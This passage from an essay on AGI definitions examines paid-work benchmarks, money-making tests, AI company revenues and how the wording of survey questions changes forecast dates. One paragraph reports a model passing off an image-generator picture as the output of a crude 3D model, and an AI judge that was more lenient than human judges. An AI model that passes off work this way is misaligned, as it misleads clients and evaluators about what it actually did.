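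Mazeika and colleagues also measure success in money, and their results show how counting tasks differs from counting wages. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were low-paid ones, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or about 1.2%.

Another of their measures, "autoflation", is the percentage fall in the cost of completing a fixed list of projects when the client uses the cheapest method that produces acceptable work. Suppose the list contains a $200 logo and an $800 floor plan, and an AI system can make the logo for $20 but can't draw the plan. The cost of the list falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18%. The weights are fixed, as they are with a base year, so the logo stays on the list however cheap it becomes.

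Checking the work is a large part of the difficulty. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that should have produced the picture was a crude, untextured shape. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges. Testing whether a system outperforms humans therefore still requires people to open the files and check them.

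The Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that involves talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham add that the judges must be able to see or hear the result, which skews the test towards design, video and sound. Completing 41% of these projects is therefore much less than completing 41% of remote work, and less still than doing most paid work.

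### Single tasks and whole jobs

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work. The type of work explains some of the gap, since models were better at writing reports than at making animations. Project length seems to explain less than one might expect, since the Center for AI Safety found that models were no more likely to fail at projects that had taken people longer.

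A more general reason is that doing each part of a job well is easier than doing the whole job. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a system does each one correctly 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it completes all ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. The system would score 95% on a test of separate steps, but an employer would find mistakes in about four jobs out of ten. People make mistakes too, but experienced workers often notice and fix them before moving on to the next step.

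Jobs also include work that nobody writes down as a task, such as finding out what the client really wants. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply complete instructions, and models did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context. Brand and Burnham expect that even models with top scores would change how people work more than they would replace workers. People would spend less time producing things and more time delegating and checking, as programmers have begun to do.

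A job can also disappear before any machine can do its tasks. Electric street lights put lamplighters out of work, though no machine could climb a ladder and light a gas lamp. Counting lost jobs can therefore overstate what machines can do, just as counting automatable tasks can overstate how many workers machines could replace. Experts in surveys also give very different dates depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations.

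If progress is gradual, it may be impossible to say on which day a system passes. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI performance on over 6,000 job tasks, collecting more than 60,000 evaluations. They found that AI had improved steadily across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Many tasks may therefore be close to the pass mark at the same time, and a slightly stricter quality standard could change whether the system passes. The study covers only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so physical work may follow a different pattern.

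### Machines that earn money by themselves

Other tests also use money as the measure, but the AI has to earn it. Suleyman's test requires an AI system to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a larger version, which the podcaster Lex Fridman put to Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, in March 2026. Fridman asked whether AI could start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion, and whether this might happen within five to 20 years. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

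He then qualified his answer, telling Fridman, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." Later in the interview he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

The iPhone objection doesn't apply to these tests, because the machine has to act on its own. An iPhone would never do anything with $100,000 in its owner's bank account, and Meta's advertising software has never founded a company.

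But a machine with one lucrative skill could pass Suleyman's test. A trading program might reach $1 million by exploiting small price differences between exchanges, yet be unable to write a letter. Fridman's test is harder to pass with one skill, because a company needs a product, customers and accounts. However, a system that excelled at designing one kind of app could hire people to do everything else, as human founders do, so the test would need a rule about how much help is allowed.

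A program could pass Suleyman's test by luck more easily than it seems. In a fair game of chance, a player with no skill can have a one in ten chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million before going broke. If a developer ran 20 copies of a program with those odds, each making separate bets, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. If the developer published only a successful run, it would look like evidence of AGI.

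Repeating the test would remove most of the effect of luck. A player with no skill would have about a 1 in 600 chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts. The attempts would have to be independent, because ten copies that all bet on the same share would win or lose together. To keep a system from passing on one lucrative skill, the test could use ten different businesses, chosen after the system was built. But then the main evidence would be the range of businesses rather than the profit, so the test would have become a work-based one.

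Another weakness of Fridman's test is that a company's worth is what investors will pay for it. If one investor buys 1% of a new company for $10 million, the company is worth $1 billion on paper, even if it has no customers. Huang's qualification makes the test even easier, because a company that collapsed a week later would still pass. His two answers are consistent, but his claim is much weaker than the word AGI suggests.

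Failing these tests is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. Educated adults have general intelligence, yet very few of them could multiply their money by ten in several months or found a billion-dollar company.

### The case for economic definitions

The strongest defence of work-based definitions is that AGI doesn't have to be a scientific concept. 4gravitons' blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* responds to Shannon Vallor, who compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed was released by burning. The post largely accepts her point that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, but it compares AGI to the word processor. No science of "processing words" ties together typing, correcting and formatting, and people still pay writers. Even so, everyone knows what a word processor is, because it took over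 a bundle of tasks that offices used to pay many people to do. AGI could similarly be a product that covers a much larger bundle, enough that employers stop hiring people for those tasks.

This is a good answer to the charge that AGI is meaningless. It is less convincing as a claim about what the term has always meant, since the definition in Goertzel's book didn't include paid work.

Economic tests also catch failures that cognitive tests can miss. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, about 36% of the AI deliveries were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. A model can do well at mathematics and reading and still send a client a file that won't open. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of these failures to weak cognitive abilities, such as checking visual work, so cognitive tests can help explain the failures that economic tests reveal.

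Unlike profit, broad success at work would be evidence of general intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI system able to do all current remote work would probably have many of the same general abilities as people, and could therefore take on new jobs as they appeared. They add that the system must not have overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular tasks without the abilities behind them. This is hard to check with a fixed list of jobs. A better test would include some occupations that didn't exist when the developers built the system, and give it the same training as a new employee.

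The word-processor argument would, awkwardly, make the arrival of AGI depend on adoption as well as on the machine. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so they test what models can do instead of waiting for adoption figures. A work-based definition can likewise count the work a system is able to do, valued at the wages of a fixed year, whether or not anyone uses it for that work yet.

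## What can AI revenue tell us about what AI can do?

Testing AI systems on paid work takes hundreds of projects and many human judges. Revenue seems like an easier measure because customers judge the work when they decide whether to keep paying. Fast-growing revenue is good evidence that a system is useful for something, but much weaker evidence that it is general. Low revenue doesn't show that a system lacks ability, because a capable system can fail to make money for many reasons.

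### From ability to profit

A developer's profit depends on what its system can do, how much work customers give the system, how much the developer can charge given its competition, and how much the system costs to train and run. Suppose a system could do office work that now costs employers $1 trillion a year in wages.

1. Customers give it only a tenth of this work, which would have cost them $100 billion in wages.
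2. Competition holds the price to a tenth of those wages, so the developer's revenue is $10 billion.
3. Running the system costs $9 billion and training it costs $4 billion, so the developer loses $3 billion.

If customers gave the system three-tenths of the work and paid three-tenths of the wages, revenue would be $90 billion. Running costs would triple to $27 billion and training would still cost $4 billion, so the developer's profit would be $59 billion, even though the system's abilities are the same in both cases.

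Customers may hold back because nobody has turned the model into something they can use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built with it, the first users, and the slower adaptation of everyone else. Language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. A model might understand tax law well but earn nothing from accountants until somebody connects it to their software.

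Costs can also change quickly, so a company's profit can fall without its models becoming less intelligent. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third, its revenue grew by 47%, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, the company blamed the loss largely on $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year ones.

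### A general system that earns little

Competition alone could keep a very capable system from making much money. Suppose three companies each develop a system that can do any office job as well as an expert, at a computing cost of $2 an hour. Employers pay people $40 an hour for the same work. A company with no rivals could charge $30 and still find plenty of customers. But three competing companies would each have a reason to undercut the others until the price was barely above cost, perhaps $2.10.

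If employers buy 10 billion hours a year, roughly the work of five million full-time employees, they save $379 billion. The three developers take in $21 billion, spend $20 billion on computing and split the remaining $1 billion evenly. Even if training had cost nothing, each would need 300 years to make $100 billion in profit. Yet all three systems would be AGI by METR's definition, which covers only non-physical work.

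Real competition is less extreme, because models differ in quality and switching takes effort. But OpenAI has been cutting prices to attract business customers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that in October the company released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. It also reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of weekly users. The other billion or so don't pay, so OpenAI's revenue barely reflects what they gain from it. Advertising will change that somewhat, and could add billions in revenue without any improvement in the models.

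### How much of the value do innovators keep?

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. He put the innovators' initial share at around 7% and assumed that competition eroded it by about 20% a year, which would bring it below 1% after nine years.

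If an AI developer kept 2.2% of the social value it created, it would need to create about $4.5 trillion of value to make $100 billion in profit ($100 billion divided by 0.022). If it kept 22%, it would need to create only about $450 billion. A company with little competition can keep a larger share, so it could reach a profit threshold with a much less useful system.

The 2.2% is an average for a whole economy over half a century, so it may be far off for one company. Nordhaus also counted only profit above an ordinary return on investment, whereas the reported threshold seems to have counted all profit. The difference could be large for a business that needs as much capital as AI does.

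AI developers might keep more than 2.2% because few companies can afford to train a leading model, and because a developer can sell access to a model while keeping its weights secret. But rivals catch up quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) estimate in *AGI is not a milestone* that Chinese companies are at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Competitors can also use a model's outputs to help train their own models, which is called distillation.

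Suppliers also take a large share of the value. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* discusses OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. So some of the value that an AI developer doesn't keep goes to data centre owners and chipmakers rather than to consumers.

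### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The latest quarterly figures, for July to September 2026, are not equally reliable. Anthropic published its figures in the prospectus it filed with US regulators before listing its shares on 19 November. OpenAI's come from press reports about a presentation to investors. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on one unnamed person.

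| | OpenAI (press reports) | Anthropic (filing) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Revenue times four | $40 billion | $67.8 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | about +$2.5 billion |
| Operating result | not reported | −$0.57 billion |
| Net result | not reported | −$23.3 billion |

"Adjusted" results leave out some costs, including the shares a company gives its staff. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), puts the cost of these shares at $2.6 billion for OpenAI, citing unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. Including it would take OpenAI's loss to about $13.5 billion. Anthropic's adjusted result also leaves out about $2 billion for matching donations to charity.

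Anthropic had a net loss of about $104 billion over nine months, mainly because its valuation rose. The company had raised money through notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the valuation rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Under a contract that counted net profit, this loss would have put Anthropic about $104 billion further from a profit target, even though investors valued the company more highly.

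Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the cash coming in. There is no reported figure for OpenAI's third quarter, and its operating loss is a poor guide to cash burn, because paying staff in shares uses no cash, while building data centres uses a lot of cash before it appears as a cost. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable because its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, though it reported an operating loss of $0.7 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period.

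Run rates need even more care. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI told investors in September its run rate was about $50 billion. That is plausible for a growing company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue. Later that month Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. If OpenAI earned a twelfth of that in September, or $5.8 billion, then July and August together brought in only $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion, which is less per month than in the spring. Either Axios' figure includes something besides ordinary revenue or it is too high.

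The iXBT article also points out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't strictly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue and the $20 as a cost. For some of these sales, OpenAI counts only the $80 as revenue, which results in the same profit.

Anthropic will need to keep growing to make a profit. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At last quarter's rate, its revenue over a year would be slightly less than that $69.8 billion. The offer price still valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, which makes sense only if buyers expect total profits far above $100 billion. They are mostly paying for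 models that Anthropic hasn't built yet, so the share price isn't good evidence of what Claude can do now.

### Wider use and heavier use

The number of firms using AI has grown much more slowly than AI revenue. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms that reported using AI in the Census Bureau's survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was about 13 times its level a year earlier.

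Much of the difference comes from existing customers spending more. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The survey doesn't capture this increase because it counts each firm once, whether one employee asks a chatbot trivial questions or AI agents write most of the firm's software.

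The earnings of companies that buy AI have changed less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Perhaps the agents aren't very good, or perhaps companies pay for the reorganisation first and benefit later. Or the agents may work well, but competition passes the gains on to the companies' customers. If every insurer halves the cost of handling a claim and cuts its premiums by as much as it saves, policyholders gain and no insurer reports higher earnings.

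### Why Patel thinks revenue reveals missing abilities

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that modest revenue is good evidence that AI isn't yet general. He takes AGI to mean a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He calls it "cope" to blame low revenue on the time technology takes to spread.

Patel points out that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is risky and new employees need months to settle in. A human-like AI would be much easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes and learn from other copies of itself. Employers can't be sure how good a job applicant is, but they could copy an AI that had already done the job well. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who notes that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy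 immediately and that AGI could do whatever they do.

Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel thinks companies would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. He concludes that AI developers earn far less than that because their models are much less capable than human workers.

Patel thinks the main ability AI models lack is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that nobody has to build a training programme for the biologist each time a laboratory prepares its slides differently. Most jobs involve many such small tasks, which change from day to day.

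Patel treats high revenue as a necessary condition for AGI, not a sufficient one, so the profits from iPhones and advertising software don't refute his argument. He expects AI developers to earn hundreds of billions by 2030 without having reached AGI.

The gap has narrowed since he wrote that revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or 10,000 times too low. If "tens of trillions" means $30 trillion, that is about 1,700 times the combined 2025 revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 280 times their annualized revenue for the latest quarter.

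Patel's estimate of trillions also depends on the price. If several developers offered human-like AI, companies could pay less for it than they would be willing to, and he expects competition between developers to stay fierce. Doing all $30 trillion of work would bring in $1.5 trillion at about 5% of human wages, as in the example of the three rivals, and $300 billion at 1%. Shortages of computing could push prices up again, but then much of the money might go to chip makers, so total spending on AI computing would be a better test of his argument than developers' revenue. Low prices probably don't explain the whole gap, though, because we would notice the missing jobs if AI were replacing most knowledge workers for very little money.

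### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and computers did, and reject the idea that a capable system would quickly transform the economy. Companies need useful products, trained staff and new ways of organising work, and governments need to adapt laws. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged under 3% a year, and it was remarkable because it continued for decades.

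They use medical research to show how rules can limit an AI, however capable it is. Medical researchers sometimes have to run large experiments on people, and society shouldn't let an AI do that by itself, so AI can't fully take over the job even if it knows more medicine than any researcher. They think similar but less extreme obstacles exist in nearly every job.

Immigration may support their argument better than Patel's. A surgeon who moves to another country often has to spend years requalifying before she can operate, though her skill hasn't changed. But many office jobs need no licence, and a company that wants a competent report writer can hire one next week, so Patel has the better argument about these jobs.

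Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Patel that learning from experience is an unsolved problem and that current systems would fail at many real tasks. They mainly disagree with him about what would happen if someone solved the learning problem.

People can disagree about what today's AI revenue shows because they disagree about how likely it would be if AI could already do most office jobs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two people both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI can do most office jobs, and a 60% chance of revenue like today's if it can't. One agrees with Patel and might put the chance of such low revenue at 5% if AI can do those jobs. After seeing the revenue, she should think there is only about an 8% chance that it can (0.05 divided by 0.65). The other expects adoption to take decades and might put that 5% at 50% instead. He should end up at about 45%,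 close to where he started.

Each side also has a way to avoid being proved wrong. Someone who believes adoption is slow can explain any disappointing revenue as a delay. Patel says that whenever models reach his old definition of AGI without earning trillions, he will conclude that the definition was too narrow. If so, "AGI would earn trillions" is part of his definition of AGI rather than a prediction.

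### Evidence that could separate the two

AI developers are a good test case because they have few of the usual reasons to delay adopting AI. Their staff understand the technology, their managers believe in it, and they don't pay a markup for their own models. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September, yet Financial Express reports that its staff grew by about 170% in a year, to roughly 5,300. If Claude could do an engineer's whole job, the company would presumably have hired fewer people. This supports Patel's argument but isn't conclusive, because revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, so Claude may have made each new employee more valuable.

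The spread of AI in programming suggests that adoption doesn't have to take decades. AI coding tools became a large business within a few years, and Patel makes an exception for coding when he says that AI isn't providing much value. But programmers can often choose their own tools, and automatic tests catch many mistakes before they do any harm, while a hospital or bank has neither advantage. Adoption can be fast when a system is useful and its errors are easy to find, but that may not be true of most work.

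Spending after models stop improving would also be useful evidence. If slow adoption is the problem, a model's sales should keep rising for years as customers find new uses for it, but if missing abilities are the problem, sales should level off soon after each release. Developers replace their models too often for anyone to see clearly which happens. The Information links OpenAI's faster growth to demand for its newer models, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's slower quarter was partly due to the quality of its models compared with rivals'. Both observations fit Patel's view, but they may only show customers switching developers.

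The most direct test would be a long trial in ordinary offices. Researchers could give an AI system the same access, training and feedback as new employees for six months, with managers who wanted it to succeed. If it kept making mistakes people had corrected in the first week, the problem would be ability. If it became as good as the other new employees but companies elsewhere still didn't use it, the problem would be adoption. Ideally, the trial would include several occupations, since the answer could easily differ between insurance claims and legal advice.

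### Revenue and generality

Revenue is better evidence of ability when customers can easily stop paying. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, so one that increases its spending ninefold has probably found something worth paying for. Enthusiasm or fear of falling behind might explain a few months of such growth, but they are less likely to explain years of it.

But when companies charge by use, revenue measures how much text a model processes, not how much work it finishes. If one model needs five times as much text as another to fix the same bug, it earns five times as much at the same price per word. Some customers may also be paying for outputs to train a competing model, and that revenue is a different kind of evidence from a law firm's payments for contracts.

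Total revenue is even weaker evidence of generality. One AI company might earn $54 billion of its $60 billion from programming, while another earns $1 billion from each of 60 occupations. Their totals would be the same, but only the second company's revenue would be much evidence of a general system. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, over 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year, but the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue. Even having many customers doesn't show breadth if most of them are buying help with code.

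A breakdown of revenue by type of work would be more useful than the total, especially if it showed how much human help each type needed. Growth in programming revenue alone could take an AI company past $100 billion in profit. Steady sales to nurses, auditors, teachers and planners, who need very different things from a system, would be much better evidence that the system was general, even if they added up to a tenth as much.

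## How does the choice of definition change a forecast of AGI?

Small changes to the wording of a question about AGI can move the forecast date by decades. Some of this difference is reasonable, because harder milestones should take longer to reach. But AI researchers have also given dates more than 50 years apart for two milestones that should arrive at about the same time.

### Every task and every occupation

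AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks some of them when machines will be able to do every task and others when machines will be able to do every occupation.

The question about tasks concerns "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, defines this as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations concerns "full automation of labor", which exists when all occupations are fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, counts an occupation as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself,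 such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

In all four surveys, the researchers' combined forecast put full automation of labour much later than high-level machine intelligence. A consistent forecaster should not expect this delay, because an occupation is a set of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

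| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024, before GPT-5 existed. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues and that about 10% replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

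The gap is much smaller at low probabilities. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation of labour by 2037, a gap of ten years.

Nobody knows exactly why the gap is so large. It can persist partly because different people answer the two questions, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so no respondent sees both dates and notices that they conflict. The 2023 survey also prepared people for the occupation question in a way it may not have for the task question. It first asked them about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. People who have just thought of such an occupation will probably give a later date.

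In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz suggests that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job. The instruction to think about feasibility should have ruled this out, but respondents may not have followed it.

A single date from these surveys is therefore weak evidence of when AI will be able to do all human work. The trend is better evidence, because both dates have moved closer since 2016, by 19 years for tasks and 40 years for occupations.

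The threshold also matters when the rest of the wording stays the same. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people were paid to do in 2018 within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. This gap is easier to defend than the one in AI Impacts' surveys, because automating 99% of tasks is harder than automating 90%. But a forecaster who says that AI will do "nearly all" work by some date could mean either threshold.

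### Three definitions and their dates

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two well-known AGI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) another AGI question in April and May 2026. The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026, and the table gives some of the main criteria for each question.

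| Question | What the system must do | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a conversation test, do as well as the top quarter of students in SAT mathematics, learn a difficult Atari game | About 1,800 users | August 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to expose it, assemble a complicated model car | About 1,900 users | October 2032 |
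| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Experts; superforecasters | 2050; 2047 |

The order makes sense, since a system could hold a conversation and build a model car long before it could outperform the best tenth of tax lawyers. But the criteria don't explain the whole gap of about 18 years between the forecasts for Metaculus's general AI and the experts' AGI, because different people made the forecasts.

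The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that it would, and the median date if it did was 2050. The experts put 25% of the conditional probability before 2039 and 75% before 2065. The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). That happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is roughly 2057, about seven years later than a headline of "AGI by 2050" would suggest. The calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

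Forecasts can give different dates even when they use identical criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on a site where people bet on forecasts, copies the Metaculus criteria for general AI but has shown an expected date of 2036. The difference may be partly due to timing and partly to how each site summarises its forecasts. Metaculus shows a median, whereas an expected date is an average, which a few very late forecasts can make much later. For example, forecasts of 2030, 2032 and 2055 have a median of 2032 and an average of 2039.

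The median Metaculus forecasts have moved later even though AI has improved. In December 2024, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2026. By July 2026, it was August 2028. In February 2025, the median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, but a copy saved by the Longterm Wiki in March 2026 shows September 2032.

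Forecasters' growing pessimism seems more likely to be about the criteria than about AI itself. The criteria for weakly general AI include a conversation test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. A system might be able to pass such a test years before anyone sets one up.

### When definitions are not the cause

The effect of the definition is clearer when the same people forecast different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2030 as the median date for an AI that succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Their conditional date for AGI was 20 years later. Differences between groups of forecasters were smaller. For the software milestone, superforecasters gave 2028 and members of the public gave 2037, a gap of nine years.

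The choice of forecasters can matter much more than that. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic staff the same questions. Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030. This second comparison is less clean because many Anthropic staff were judging programming, while other workers may have been judging nursing or roofing.

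Some of the biggest disagreements about AGI would remain even if everyone agreed on its definition. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They work with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%), although their definition sets a lower standard of ability. That definition also limits cost, which could delay AGI, but hardly by more than ten years. The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. It also had newer evidence, a METR report estimating that Anthropic was advancing AI at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

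Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who discuss AI timelines are often talking about different things. But he disagrees with the AI Futures Project even about a milestone they define the same way, AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers. The project thinks this will probably arrive in 2027, and he puts the chance below 50%.

### What each definition makes a forecaster predict

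Under a cognitive definition, a forecaster has to predict when a system's weakest ability will reach the human standard. The total score can be misleading because it can rise while that ability doesn't improve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total AGI score rose by 30 points in 29 months, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, so extending the trend in that score gives no date. The forecaster has to guess when somebody will find a way for models to keep learning, and progress in mathematics is little help with that.

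Requiring every ability also lowers the odds of reaching AGI by a given date. Suppose each of the ten abilities has a 90% chance of reaching full marks by 2030. If the chances were independent, the chance that all ten did would be 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). Progress in one ability often helps with others, so the true figure would be higher, but it could not be above 90%.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. They were probably right, though it is hard to be certain without a published score for a 2026 model. The score isn't meant to predict automation, so someone who expects a model to reach 100% in 2030 still needs a separate forecast of what will happen to jobs.

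Work-based definitions add requirements for reliability and cost. Suppose an AI system can do an accountant's job as well as a good accountant. The accountant costs $40 an hour, while the system costs $3,200 an hour and its cost halves every year. The system already passes a test that ignores cost. In four years, when it costs $200 an hour, it will meet the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the human cost. It will take a little over six years to meet AI Impacts' requirement that machines be cheaper than people. At that rate, falling from five times the human cost to the same cost takes about 2.3 years, whatever the starting cost.

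Reliability can cause a similar delay. If the system makes a serious mistake in 20% of its accounts and the rate halves every year, it will take more than four years to get below 1%. Two forecasters could therefore disagree by several years about the same system if one imagines an impressive demonstration and the other an accountant whose work nobody needs to check.

A forecast that uses a money-based definition also depends on prices, competitors and adoption, which don't always move in the same direction as ability. Faster-than-expected progress across the industry could reasonably lead a forecaster to expect work-based AGI sooner but the profit threshold later, because more companies would be selling equally good systems.

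### Three dates for the same system

To see how much business conditions can matter, suppose a company releases an AI system in 2030 whose abilities never change. Its profits depend only on how many customers it wins and what it can charge, and the threshold is $100 billion in cumulative profit. If the company has few rivals, it earns $10 billion in 2030, and its annual profit then doubles every year or every two years, depending on how quickly customers adopt the system. If strong rivals keep prices low, it earns $5 billion a year indefinitely. The table shows cumulative profit in billions of dollars.

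| End of year | Profit doubles every year | Profit doubles every two years | Profit stays flat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2031 | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| 2032 | 70 | 44 | 15 |
| 2033 | 150 | 72 | 20 |
| 2034 | 310 | 112 | 25 |

The company passes the $100 billion threshold in 2033 if profit doubles every year, in 2034 if it doubles every two years, and at the end of 2049 if it stays flat. A forecaster who knew exactly what the system could do and when it would be released could still be wrong by 16 years about when it became AGI under the profit definition.

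Counting earlier losses can add to the delay. If the company had lost $50 billion before 2030 and had to recover that first, it would need $150 billion in profits. If profits doubled every year, it would still get there in 2033, at the end of the year. If they doubled every two years, the date would move to 2035, and if they stayed flat, to 2059.

If the company only has to be "able to generate" the profit, as in the reported contract, a convincing forecast could meet the condition before any of these dates. By the end of 2030, the fastest-growing version of the company has made only $10 billion. But a judge who believed its managers' forecast of $150 billion by 2033 would declare AGI then, three years before the accounts showed the profit. The declaration could even come in 2029, before the company had sold anything.

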